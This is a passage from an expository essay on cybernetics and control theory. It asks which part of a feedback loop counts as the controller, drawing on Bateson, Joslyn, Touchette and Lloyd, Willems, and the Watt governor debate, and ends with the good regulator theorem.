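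The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier in *The Cybernetics of "Self"* (1971), arguing that when the parts of a system all act on each other, no part can have one-sided control over the rest. The governor of a steam engine, despite its name, is itself acted on by the engine. Its position depends on the engine's speed, which depends on what the governor did a moment before, so the governor's behaviour is partly an effect of its own earlier behaviour.

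Bateson's essay is about alcoholism. A drinker who relies on "self-control" assumes that one part of a person, the will, is separate from the rest and can command it. Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to begin by admitting that they are powerless over alcohol. Bateson thought this was right, because the will belongs to the same alcoholic personality it is supposed to fight.

The biologist Francisco Varela, in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), treated control and autonomy as two ways to describe a system. In a control description, events outside the system are inputs that determine what it does. In an autonomy description, the system's own organisation determines what it does, and the same events are disturbances that it copes with in its own way. The bacterium that digests lactose can be described either way, though its molecules do the same things in both cases. A biologist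 who adds IPTG to switch on a gene treats the IPTG as an input, while a biologist who studies how cells survive a change of food treats the new sugar as a disturbance. Joslyn quotes a 1979 paper in which Joseph Goguen and Varela call separating a system from its environment the most fundamental act of systems theory.

The difficulties of the other accounts make this view more plausible. Each account yields a direction only after someone has decided whether the heater belongs to the controller, which link counts as perception, whose wants matter, or whether the air channels heat or merely supplies it. If direction were a plain fact about the loop, we would expect to find it without such a decision.

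Each of these arguments is weaker on its own. Glanville uses "controls" to mean "makes it switch", and in that sense a cat that switches the thermostat by brushing against it controls it. A role also doesn't have to depend on a point of view. "Landlord" is a role, but who owns the house is the same from every point of view. Glanville's later essay *A Cybernetic musing* (2014) is more careful. It reserves "circular control" for cases in which X controls Y while Y controls X, and contrasts these with control guided by feedback, in which X controls Y.

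Bateson's argument is sound, but it is about one-sided control, which a toaster's timer has but no feedback controller has. Even though the governor and the engine affect each other, they can do so in different ways.

These writers belonged to a broader movement, second-order cybernetics, which began in the early 1970s. According to Heylighen and Joslyn, it started from the premise that every model of a system leaves out whatever does not matter for the modeller's purpose, so we should not confuse the model with the system. They accept this premise, and point out that Ashby and other founders of cybernetics did too, but they think the movement went too far when many of its members gave up mathematical models altogether. The premise does not imply that the direction of control depends on the observer, because modellers can choose which parts of a system to include without choosing which part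 controls which.

### Three ways to group the same parts

Joslyn divides a control system into three parts: the environment that causes the disturbances, the regulator that acts against them, and the controlled variable as the system senses it. In the heated room, these are the weather, the thermostat with its furnace, and the air temperature. An observer can describe the system by grouping any two of these parts and setting the pair against the third.

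In the *feedback* grouping, the regulator and the temperature form one system, which the weather disturbs from outside. Engineers usually see the room this way. Joslyn puts the air temperature inside the control system, even though the air is out in the world, because the temperature is tightly linked to the regulator and is not a source of disturbance.

The *intentional* grouping puts the weather and the temperature together and leaves the regulator in the background. The temperature then seems to stay constant by itself in any weather, as if the room had a mind. A car on cruise control gives the same impression when it keeps its speed over hills, and so do one's own eyes in a mirror when they stay fixed while the head turns. Joslyn compares this view with Dennett's intentional stance and thinks it is useful, and sometimes necessary, when the regulator is hidden.

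The *stimulus-response* grouping puts the weather and the regulator together, with the temperature as background. Cold nights are followed by more heating, so the weather looks like a stimulus and the heating like a response. Powers called this impression a behavioural illusion. Joslyn explains that it is so common in the study of animals because an observer can see the disturbances and the animal's actions from outside, but not its perceptions. The steady temperature is easy to overlook, though the pattern depends on it. If someone turns the dial down to 15 °C, the same cold night produces less heating.

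Nothing in the room favours one of these groupings over the others, so Glanville is right that the observer has a choice, though a limited one. Joslyn notes that in the intentional grouping the weather can appear to be counteracting the furnace. He rejects this reading because the furnace responds when the weather changes, but the weather does not respond when something else makes the furnace run harder, and this is true from any point of view.

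### Changing one part at a time

Anyone can repeat this test by changing one part of the system from outside and watching the others. For the heater described earlier, with the dial at 20 °C and 100 degrees of heating per degree of error, the results would be as follows.

| Intervention | Outdoors | Heating | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5 °C | 24.75 degrees | 19.75 °C |
| colder night | −15 °C | 34.65 degrees | 19.65 °C |
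| heater forced to 30 degrees | −5 °C | 30 degrees | 25 °C |
| heater locked at 24.75 degrees on the colder night | −15 °C | 24.75 degrees | 9.75 °C |

These results show a direction, from the weather to the heating, however one groups the parts. But this is the opposite of what people mean by control. If the controller were simply the part that others depend on and that depends on nothing, the weather would control the heater. Inside the loop, the thermostat and the air each respond to the other, so there is no such one-way dependence.

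A weathervane also follows the weather without affecting it, but it controls nothing. The heater differs in its effect on the room's temperature, shown in the last column of the table. When the night turns colder, the temperature hardly changes, but if the heater is locked, it falls by ten degrees. The test therefore needs a third variable besides the weather and the heater, one that stays nearly constant while both of them change but not when the heater cannot respond. In this sense, the heater controls the *temperature* against the *weather*.

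Even this does not fully settle the direction, because the loop also keeps the heating steadier than it would otherwise be. If the thermostat's coil is held at 19.75 °C in a small water bath, turning the dial up by one degree makes the thermostat call for 100 more degrees of heating. With the coil back in the air of the room, the same turn adds only 0.99 degrees of heating, because the room warms up and most of the error disappears. The room's response therefore reduces the dial's effect on the heating by a factor of 101, the same factor by which the heater's response reduces the weather's effect on the room.

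So an observer who cared about the amount of heating could say that the room controls that amount against changes in the dial. This sounds strange only because people turn the dial to get a certain temperature, not a certain amount of heating. The interventions show what each half of the loop keeps steady, but not which of these effects is the loop's purpose.

The test also assumes that the weather is outside the loop. This is almost true for a detached house. In a block of flats, however, the surroundings include the flat next door. Forcing the heater on warms that flat slightly, so its thermostat turns its heating down, and the flat is no longer an independent source of disturbance. The experimenter has to draw the boundary around everything that responds, which requires already knowing something about what responds. This circularity is mild, because the experimenter can start with a rough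 boundary, run the test and redraw it.

### What a bit of perception can buy

Information theory offers another way to compare the two sides of the loop. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system X is in state x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

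Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that perception limits how much uncertainty a controller can remove. If X is the state of the controlled system before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards and C the state of the controller, then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the uncertainty that the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any action could remove without a sensor. I(X;C) is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the controller's state reduces uncertainty about the system. Each bit of information the controller has about the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

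Their example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, which are equally likely at the start. The goal is 0, and the controller can only leave the state alone or flip it.

- With a perfect sensor, the controller leaves a 0 alone and flips a 1. The system always ends at 0, so the controller has removed the full bit of uncertainty.
- With no sensor, flipping or not flipping makes no difference, because the two states remain equally likely. The controller removes nothing.
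- With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the system ends at 1 in a tenth of cases. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. This is also the mutual information between the system and the sensor's reading.

The proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), treats a controller with a sensor as a collection of controllers without one. Each reading narrows down the states the system might be in, and the controller then applies the same action to all the states that remain. That action can reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most ΔH_open. The reading has already removed I(X;C) on average, so the total reduction cannot exceed ΔH_open + I(X;C).

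A controller may do worse than the limit. Suppose the system already starts at 0 nine times out of ten, and the controller still acts on the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. The sensor supplies about 0.21 bits of information, but the system still ends at 1 in a tenth of cases, just as it would if the controller never acted.

How much a controller needs to sense depends on the actions it has. An action that sets the system to 0 from either state removes the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd also consider a case that does need a sensor, a chaotic sequence in which each number x is followed by rx(1 − x). At the settings of r they study, small differences grow on average by a factor of 2^λ at each step, where λ is a positive number that depends on r. A controller that changes r without measuring x only adds to the uncertainty. To keep x within a small range,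 the controller needs at least as many bits per step from its sensor as the smallest λ among the available settings of r. In their simulation, small adjustments to r held x close to 0.7355 for a hundred steps, and the sequence became erratic again as soon as the adjustments stopped.

The bound gives a precise reason for Turchin's view that controllers usually need perception. But it does not identify the controller, because mutual information is symmetric, meaning that the states of the system and the controller carry the same amount of information about each other. The direction comes from the order of events, in which the system has a state, the controller registers it, and the controller acts. A loop that is already running has no first event, so one could just as well begin with the heater's state, which the air registers as warmth before acting on the thermostat.

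Entropy also does not depend on the goal. A sensor that is always wrong makes the system end at 1 every time, which removes the full bit but leaves the system in the wrong state. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, and say that control requires more. They also set the boundary before they calculate anything, by merging the sensor and the actuator into one controller, and they have to choose which entropy to reduce. With the perfect sensor, the controlled system's final state is certain and the controller contains a copy of the random starting state, but only the controlled system's entropy counts towards success.

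### Influence exerted and influence undergone

Since mutual information has no direction, one might try measuring the influence in each direction separately. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) does this for any agent and environment that exchange signals in turn. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything exchanged so far, and the environment is a rule that does the same for each possible observation. These are the same kind of object except for the names of the signals, so swapping the names turns an agent into an environment.

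*Empowerment* is the influence of an agent's actions on what it later observes. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one. *Plasticity* is the influence of observations on the agent's later actions, and an agent that always does the same thing has none. Both are forms of *directed information*, which in the simplest case is

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much X's signals so far help predict Y's next signal, beyond what can be predicted from Y's earlier signals.

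An agent's plasticity is therefore the same quantity as its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment is the same quantity as its environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity, whichever of them is called the agent. Abel and colleagues add that a player with more chips can make a greater variety of bets, which raises both that player's empowerment and the opponent's possible plasticity.

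This gives Glanville some support, since the definitions don't identify either party as the controller. Abel and colleagues also suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. But if a thermostat passes this test, the mirror result means that the room does too, so the test can show that two things are in a loop but not which one is the controller.

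The two quantities can still differ in size, but a controller need not exert more influence than it undergoes, as Touchette and Lloyd's two-state system shows. With a perfect sensor, the starting state completely determines what the controller does, so the controller's plasticity is 1 bit. The final state is always 0, so the controller's action cannot help predict it, and the controller's empowerment is zero. Comparing the two quantities would therefore identify the system as the controller, even though the actual controller has done its job perfectly. A controller that ignored its sensor and flipped the state at random would have 1 bit of empowerment and no plasticity, but it would not control the system.

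One reply is to measure what could happen instead of what does. Abel and colleagues allow for this by taking the maximum empowerment over a set of possible agents. Some agent in the controller's position could have brought about either state, so the position's potential empowerment is 1 bit. This is close to Dennett's idea that a controller can bring about whichever state it wants. But the measure describes the position rather than the controller that occupies it, so a thermostat with its wires crossed has the same potential empowerment over the room as one that works.

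Actual empowerment and plasticity limit each other, unlike potential empowerment and plasticity. For a given agent in a given environment, the sum of the two over the same period cannot exceed what the narrower of the two channels can carry. Abel and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light switches at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can receive the most new information there. At the other end, the mouse has the most influence because the lever fully determines the light.

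All these numbers depend on where the boundary between controller and controlled system is drawn, because the possible actions and observations have to be listed before anything can be measured. A thermostat's actions are "on" and "off" if the heater is part of the room, but amounts of heat if the heater is part of the controller. The numbers also depend on what counts as uncertain. Every agent in a deterministic environment has a plasticity of zero, so in a model with perfectly regular weather and no noise, a thermostat has no plasticity even if it switches on and off all night.

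### Which system is sensing

For very small systems, physicists can give the flow of information a sign. Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, mention the governor as a device whose sensing and responding are hard to separate because they happen at the same time. They consider two systems, X and Y, that each affect how often the other makes random jumps but never jump at the same moment. The mutual information between X and Y is a single number, but every change in it comes from a jump by one of them. If the jumps of X increase the mutual information on average, X is sensing Y. If they decrease it, X is using up information or erasing it. In a steady state, one system adds mutual information at the same average rate as the other removes it.

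One example is a pair of quantum dots, tiny traps that each hold at most one electron. The upper dot exchanges electrons with a cold reservoir, and the lower dot connects two warmer ones. When the upper dot changes much faster than the lower one, it tracks the lower dot, and the resulting information can drive a current through the lower dot against the voltage. When the lower dot is faster, the roles can be reversed, and information from the lower dot helps to cool the upper dot's reservoir. Which dot does the sensing therefore depends physically on their relative speeds, not on anyone's point of view.

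But a thermometer that follows the air without affecting it would also count as sensing the air, even though it doesn't control it. This sign is also defined only once somebody has separated X from Y. If a physicist treats both dots as one system, the information terms cancel, leaving an ordinary device that runs on a temperature difference.

### What a change of frame leaves the same

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Deciding whether a system meets any of them requires first committing to what counts as meeting it, and they call a set of such commitments a *reference frame*.

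One can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places. Zachary Kenton and colleagues noted in 2023 that whether it is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. A working thermostat adapts to the room if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts. It is hardest to decide whether it has a goal, because one could say that even a broken thermostat with a fixed output has the goal of setting the room to 20 °C, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.

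Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a reference frame to later work. The speed of a train depends on the frame, but physicists can convert measurements from one frame to another and know which quantities are the same in every frame. The comparison with physics suggests that a complete theory would need similar conversion rules and constant quantities, as well as a list of what varies with the frame.

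Much about the heated room does not depend on how we describe it. The loop gain and the results of fixing the heater's output on a cold night are the same whatever units we use, and whether we count the heater as part of the controller or the controlled system. Interventions also rule out many of the goals we might attribute to a system. If somebody opens a window, a working thermostat turns up the heat and a broken one does not, so it makes little sense to say that the broken one has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C.

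However, interventions cannot narrow the possibilities to a single goal. A system indifferent to every outcome might do anything, so no behaviour could count against that interpretation. Abel and colleagues cite this as a classic result about inferring goals from behaviour. People reject the interpretation because it predicts nothing, which is a good reason but not an experimental finding. Some frames predict a system's behaviour much better than others, which suggests that Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice of frame "arbitrary".

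Two people who disagree about whether the heater is part of the controller will still agree about how cold the room gets when the heater fails. They may also disagree about whether the heater controls the temperature against changes in the weather or the room controls the heating against changes in the dial setting. Further experiments on the loop will not settle that disagreement, and they would have to find out why somebody installed the dial.

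## Regulators that lack a sensor, a separate controller or an action

The heated room has a dial that somebody set, a coil that responds to the air and a heater that warms it. Some regulators lack one of these parts, but Turchin and Heylighen still count them as limiting cases of control, arguing that the remaining parts keep most of the properties of the full scheme. These cases show how much of that scheme a definition of control can leave out.

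### Control without perception

*Blind control* (Turchin, 1996) gives two examples in which perception is absent or grossly inadequate. A programmable electric oven runs its program without feedback from the food. A driver falls asleep, and the engine drives the car into a ditch.

Most electric ovens have a thermostat that senses the air temperature and keeps it at a set value, such as 180 °C, but they control how cooked the food is without sensing it. Whether a chicken is done after 90 minutes depends on how large it was and whether it had thawed. The oven can't correct for either, so the cook has to allow for them in advance.

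Turchin puts the sleeping driver in the same class as the cook, although most people would say that the driver has lost control of the car. The cook chose the program for its effect on the chicken, but nobody chose to send the car into the ditch. Turchin's basic scheme doesn't distinguish the two cases because it requires no goal. Dennett's definition does, because the cook can bring the chicken into various states by changing the program, while the sleeping driver can't bring the car into any state they want.

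### Control without action

A metalanguage is a language for talking about another language, such as the English in a Latin grammar for English pupils. Turchin and Heylighen treat it as control in which the action is absent or ignored, leaving only the controller's perception of the controlled system. In 1991, however, Turchin had described an action. He identified the controller as the system that uses the metalanguage and the controlled system as the one that uses the language. Descriptions flow from the language to the metalanguage. People study these descriptions, then classify sentences and construct new sentences and theories, which changes the state of the language.

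The case for control is stronger in the 1991 account. A school grammar changes how pupils write, and a logician who proves that a new axiom cannot lead to a contradiction may add it to the theory. Without such an effect, "control" seems the wrong word. A linguist who describes a language after its last speaker has died cannot change it, just as an astronomer cannot change a distant star. The phrase "absent or ignored" also covers two different situations, because an action that someone leaves out of a description still happens.

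The problem is worse if we accept both limiting cases, control without perception and control without action, because a one-way influence then counts as control in both directions. For example, outdoor air changes a thermometer's reading, but the thermometer has no noticeable effect on the air. The air would control the thermometer without perceiving it, and the thermometer would control the air just by perceiving it.

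One could reply that a limiting case shouldn't be judged by itself. A point can be the limit of a shrinking circle or a shrinking square, and the point alone doesn't show which. Similarly, it makes sense to call the oven a controller if we think of it as an ordinary controller without its food sensor. Nothing about the thermometer and the air shows which full loop, if any, they are a limiting case of.

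### A hydrogen molecule as a control system

The loop can also be complete when the controller has no representation of its own. *The Harmonic Oscillator as a Control System*, a 1996 Principia Cybernetica page by Turchin, gives a hydrogen molecule as an example. A harmonic oscillator is anything, such as a weight on a spring, that a force pulls back towards a resting position in proportion to its distance from that position.

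The controlled system is a pair of protons at a distance x from each other. The controller is the shell of electrons, which holds the protons at an equilibrium distance x₀ although their positive charges repel. Let p be the protons' momentum relative to each other, m the effective mass of the pair, F the force and k the stiffness of the bond. Turchin labels the three equations as follows:

dx/dt = p/m (perception)

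F = −k(x − x₀) (information)

dp/dt = F (action)

If something pushes one of the protons outwards, the pair gains momentum and the distance between them starts to grow. The shell pulls back with a force proportional to the excess distance, which reduces the momentum until the protons stop and turn round. They pass x₀ at full speed and come too close together, and the force pushes them apart again.

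These equations have no damping, so the oscillation never dies down. If the push gives the pair a momentum p₀, the distance between the protons oscillates around x₀ with amplitude p₀/√(mk), so doubling the momentum doubles the amplitude. The shell keeps the protons from flying apart, but it never removes the error in their distance.

Turchin acknowledges that no part of the shell stores x, which is a feature of the protons, and that no separate part holds the goal x₀. But the argument for asymmetry depended on a representation inside the controller that filters what reaches it. There is no such filter here, because every change in the distance changes the force.

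We can also move Turchin's labels one step around the loop, making the protons the controller and the shell the controlled system. The equation dp/dt = F is then the perception, because the shell's force changes the protons' momentum. The equation dx/dt = p/m is the information, and F = −k(x − x₀) is the action, because the protons' distance determines the force. The molecule then works as if the protons' goal were to keep the force near zero. The force stays near zero exactly as well as the distance stays near x₀, because the force is proportional to the error in distance.

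An electron is about 1,800 times lighter than a proton, so the shell adjusts to a new distance almost at once, which is why the force can depend on x alone. This speed does not make the shell a controller, since a thermometer also adjusts quickly to the air without controlling it.

Turchin and Heylighen concede that the oscillator lacks this asymmetry. They place it in a class of cases where the controller's action on the controlled system does not differ fundamentally from the system's action on the controller. Without that difference, the electron shell is the controller only because Turchin called it one.

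### The wide and the narrow use of the word

Joslyn considers almost the same oscillator, with friction added:

m d²x/dt² = −k₁x − k₂ dx/dt,

where k₁ is the stiffness of a spring and k₂ the damping. With any damping at all, the spring comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts. With none, it swings for ever, like Turchin's molecule. Both count as control in Joslyn's wide sense, since the mass, stiffness, damping and starting state constrain the motion. Neither counts in the strict sense, because a change in those conditions changes the motion and nothing makes up for it.

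The force between the protons also follows from a law of physics, not from a rule in Joslyn's sense. Joslyn proposes that strict control exists only where there is life. Organisms have it, and thermostats have it because organisms built them. He offers no proof, but asks how we could interpret a control system on Mars that was neither alive nor made by anything living. No such system seems to exist on Earth.

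The wide use of "control" suits the theory of metasystem transitions, but it implies that every stable object has a controller, and in some, such as the hydrogen molecule, we may be unable to say which part that is. The narrow use keeps a useful distinction but makes it harder to explain how control began, since the first multicellular organisms might no longer count as a new level. Joslyn thinks the narrow use would give a far richer account of how levels develop, but he accepts that it would exclude some physical systems with several levels, perhaps including the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction.

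The narrow use is better for asking which part of a loop is the controller, and people who want the wider idea can call it stability. But the narrow use is awkward too, because it excludes some devices that engineers design and install to control something.

### The door closer

One of these devices is the door closer. The control theorist Jan Willems (1997) uses it in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* to question how engineers think about control. A spring pulls the door shut, and a damper slows it so that it doesn't bang. The closer has no sensor, motor or power supply. A person opening the door stretches the spring, which stores the energy that closes it.

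Let θ be the angle of the door, m₁ and m₂ the inertia of the door and the closer, b the damping and s the stiffness of the spring. The closer exerts a turning force F on the door, and D is any other push on it. Ignoring friction in the hinges,

m₁ d²θ/dt² = F + D (door)

F = −(m₂ d²θ/dt² + b dθ/dt + sθ) (closer).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

(m₁ + m₂) d²θ/dt² + b dθ/dt + sθ = D.

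The designer can choose the closer's inertia, damping and stiffness. A stiff spring closes the door firmly but makes it hard to open. If the stiffness s is 10 newton-metres per radian, a steady torque of 10 newton-metres holds the door open at 1 radian, or 57°, and doubling the stiffness halves that angle. Willems recommends a light mechanism with a fairly strong spring and slightly less than critical damping. Critical damping is the least damping that keeps the door from swinging past its closed position. With the same s of 10 and a total inertia of 10 kg m² for the door and closer, it is 2√(10 × 10) = 20 newton-metre-seconds.

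A control engineer can read the door closer's equation as a feedback law that compares the door's angle with a goal of zero and sets the force according to the error and how it is changing. A computer with an angle sensor and an ideal motor could apply the same formula, and the door would move exactly the same way.

Willems points out that the door closer would then be a strange controller by the standards of a control course. Its formula uses the door's acceleration, so a computer would have to differentiate the measured angle twice. Engineers avoid this because it amplifies measurement noise, but the closer doesn't measure anything. Engineers can also usually connect a controller to a running system at any moment, whereas the closer must have the same angle and speed as the door when somebody attaches it.

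Willems's main objection is that the feedback reading has to reverse cause and effect in the closer. A physicist would naturally say that force causes motion in both the door and the closer, but in the feedback reading the angle causes the closer's force. Willems writes that, as mechanical systems, the door and the closer "play completely symmetric roles".

We could not tell the spring from the computer by watching the door, but we could by interfering with the connection. Covering the computer's angle sensor stops the motor from responding to the door, even though the motor can still move it, and feeding the sensor a false angle makes the motor push the wrong way. Neither is possible with the spring, because a single joint transmits both the motion and the force, and detaching it removes both. We therefore cannot carry out the last step of Powers's test on the spring, which is to prevent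 the suspected controller from sensing the variable while leaving it able to act.

Willems proposes to describe control as the connection of two systems, without deciding in advance which variables are inputs and which are outputs. The door's equation and the closer's equation each allow certain histories of the angle and the forces, and the connected system can follow only those that both allow. Controlling the door means choosing a second system that leaves only desirable histories. This resembles Turchin's 1992 definition of control as constraint, and it is no more help in determining which system controls the other, since the overlap between two sets is the same whichever set we start from. In *Behavioral Systems Theory*, a survey of this approach, Zerz (2008) notes that a system's law generally permits several valid interpretations of cause and effect.

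Some devices do have a fixed direction from input to output. In an ordinary circuit, one can impose a voltage and let the current follow, or impose a current and let the voltage follow. An operational amplifier, a standard electronic component, works only one way, in that imposing a voltage on its output does not produce the corresponding voltage at its input. Willems therefore regards the usual picture of inputs and outputs as natural for such devices, and very useful for many control problems.

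A thermostat also contains links that work almost entirely one way. The air bends the coil, but bending the coil by hand does not directly warm the air. Influence can therefore travel round the loop in only one direction, from air to coil to heater and back to air. This distinguishes a thermostat physically from a door closer, but it does not determine which part is the controller.

Willems still calls the door the plant and the closer the controller. He thinks the distinction makes sense only once we understand how the two came to form a system with a purpose. Somebody had a door that stayed open and attached the closer so that the door would shut.

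### The Watt governor

The governor of a steam engine is as mechanical as a door closer, but its parts are easier to separate. The philosopher William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, describes how it works:

1. The engine turns a flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle at a proportional speed.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends rise as the spindle speeds up.
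3. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve and partly closes it as they rise.
4. With less steam, the flywheel slows down. If it becomes too slow, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

Let φ be the angle between the arms and the vertical. The standard equation for their motion is

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r dφ/dt,

where ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction in the hinges. The rotation swings the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction stops them from swinging for ever. A second equation makes the change in ω depend on the valve, and therefore on φ.

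When the arms have settled at an angle, cos φ = g/(l n²ω²). Arms 40 cm long would settle at about 52° at 60 turns of the spindle a minute, and at about 59° at 66 turns. Below about 47 turns a minute they would hang straight down, so the valve opening would not change with speed and would be the same at 20 turns as at 40.

Each arm angle also sets one valve opening, so the governor has the lasting error of proportional control. Under a heavier load, the arms settle lower and the engine runs a little slower. James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) distinguishes devices that only reduce such changes in speed from those that, within their working limits, restore the machine's normal speed whatever the load. No single part of Watt's device stores a target speed, because the speed at which the engine settles depends on the linkage, the valve and the load together.

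The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists in a 1995 paper, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* Many of them explained thinking as computation with *representations*, internal states that stand in for things outside. Van Gelder imagined a governor that worked on the same principle. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the changes needed in the steam pressure and the valve, adjust the valve and repeat. This device would fit Turchin's scheme exactly. Watt's governor does the job without these separate steps. Van Gelder argued that it also does so without representations, and that minds might work in a similar way.

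His main reason was that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine determine each other at every moment, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as representation. He added that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also argued that the arms do not match the speed, because they lag behind it whenever it changes.

Bechtel replies that the arms do represent the speed. In his account, a representation carries information about something for a user that relies on that information. The arms carry information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses it. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt needed something to turn the speed into an angle that a linkage could use. Anyone who explains the governor relies on this fact, whether or not they call it representation.

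Bechtel also argues that the arms can represent the engine's speed even though they lag behind it, because a representation can be late or wrong. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued that something can represent a thing without ever having tracked it correctly. A radiation detector that has only given false alarms would still represent radiation. In reply to van Gelder's main argument, Bechtel sees no reason why the arms can't stand in for the speed while also helping to change it.

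Bechtel is right about this, because mutual influence rules out only a one-way relation. It is less clear that his account gives the loop a direction. The steam carries information about the valve to the flywheel, so we could say that the steam represents how far the valve is open. Bechtel can exclude this by appealing to function, the reason a part is there. Watt added the arms so that the valve could respond to the flywheel's speed, while the steam is there to drive machinery. This is a good answer, but like Willems's answer about the door, it depends on the device's history, not its equations.

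Bechtel's account also helps distinguish the governor from the door closer. If someone props up the governor's arms with a stick, the valve will close even though the engine is running slowly, because the arms misrepresent its speed. The door closer has no part that could misrepresent the door's angle, because its spring responds directly to the angle itself.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

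If even Watt's governor contains a representation, perhaps every successful regulator must. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed something like this in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their scheme, disturbances affect both a system and its regulator, and the states of the two together determine an outcome. An optimal regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises the theorem as requiring the simplest optimal regulator to be a homomorphic image of the system. This means that each state of the system fixes one state of the regulator, though several system states may fix the same one.

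Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that A is at least as common overall. Always producing A in that state would lower the entropy of the outcomes. For example, if A has a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.4, moving a tenth of the total probability from B to A lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state of the system. If two actions would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them in that state.

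The last step shows why the theorem proves less than its title states. Suppose either a gas heater or an electric heater can bring a house to exactly 20 °C on a cold night. A regulator that chooses between them by tossing a coin does as well as any other, but the state of the system does not determine which heater it uses. Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

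The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby's basic scheme has no path from the outcome back to the regulator. They called this arrangement *cause control*, or feedforward, and argued that it can in principle be perfect, while *error control*, or feedback, always leaves some error. Joslyn replies that the information needed for perfect cause control grows without limit as the surroundings become more complicated. A thermostat uses error control, so little about it follows from the theorem.

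Researchers in artificial life have also built many simulated creatures and robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues deal with these cases by redefining "model" so that a regulator has one if an observer can interpret its states as beliefs about its environment that change sensibly with what it senses.

In this setting, the agent's state determines its action. The action changes the environment, the environment produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a *good set* of combined states of the agent and the environment, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combined states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

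A simple thermostat can serve as an example. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor registers "cold" at 19 °C or below, "hot" at 21 °C or above, and "middle" at 20 °C. The thermostat switches on when the reading is cold, switches off when it is hot, and otherwise stays as it is. Starting with the heater on at 19 °C, it goes through this cycle:

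on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19.

These four combinations form a regulating set. In that set, the room is at 19 or 20 °C whenever the heater is on, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20 °C. Likewise, the observer can interpret "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21 °C.

These beliefs change as they should. If the heater is on and the temperature is 19 or 20, it will be 20 or 21 after one step. A reading of "hot" leaves only 21. The thermostat then switches off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21. That belief also includes 20, so the thermostat has lost some information, but Virgo and colleagues permit this as long as the belief leaves out no real possibility. Both beliefs stay within the good set, so according to the beliefs attributed to it, the thermostat always meets its goal.

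Virgo and colleagues prove that, in their setting and for a given good set and regulating set, an agent is a good regulator if and only if the matching beliefs under such an interpretation update consistently and never include a state in which its goal fails. The agent doesn't have to sense everything about its environment. The theorem also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature, though the beliefs are still about its surroundings.

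Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has one state and no moving parts, yet it can keep a door open. The theorem attributes to it a single, unchanging belief that its environment is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with each clue. The doorstop shows why the newer theorem does not support Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

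The theorem does not identify the controller either. Virgo and colleagues note that their definition of a good regulator is almost symmetric between agent and environment, and that calling the agent the regulator is a stance an observer takes. In the thermostat example, we could just as well attribute beliefs to the room. At 19 °C the room would "believe" that the heater is on, at 21 °C that it is off, and at 20 °C it would have no belief either way.

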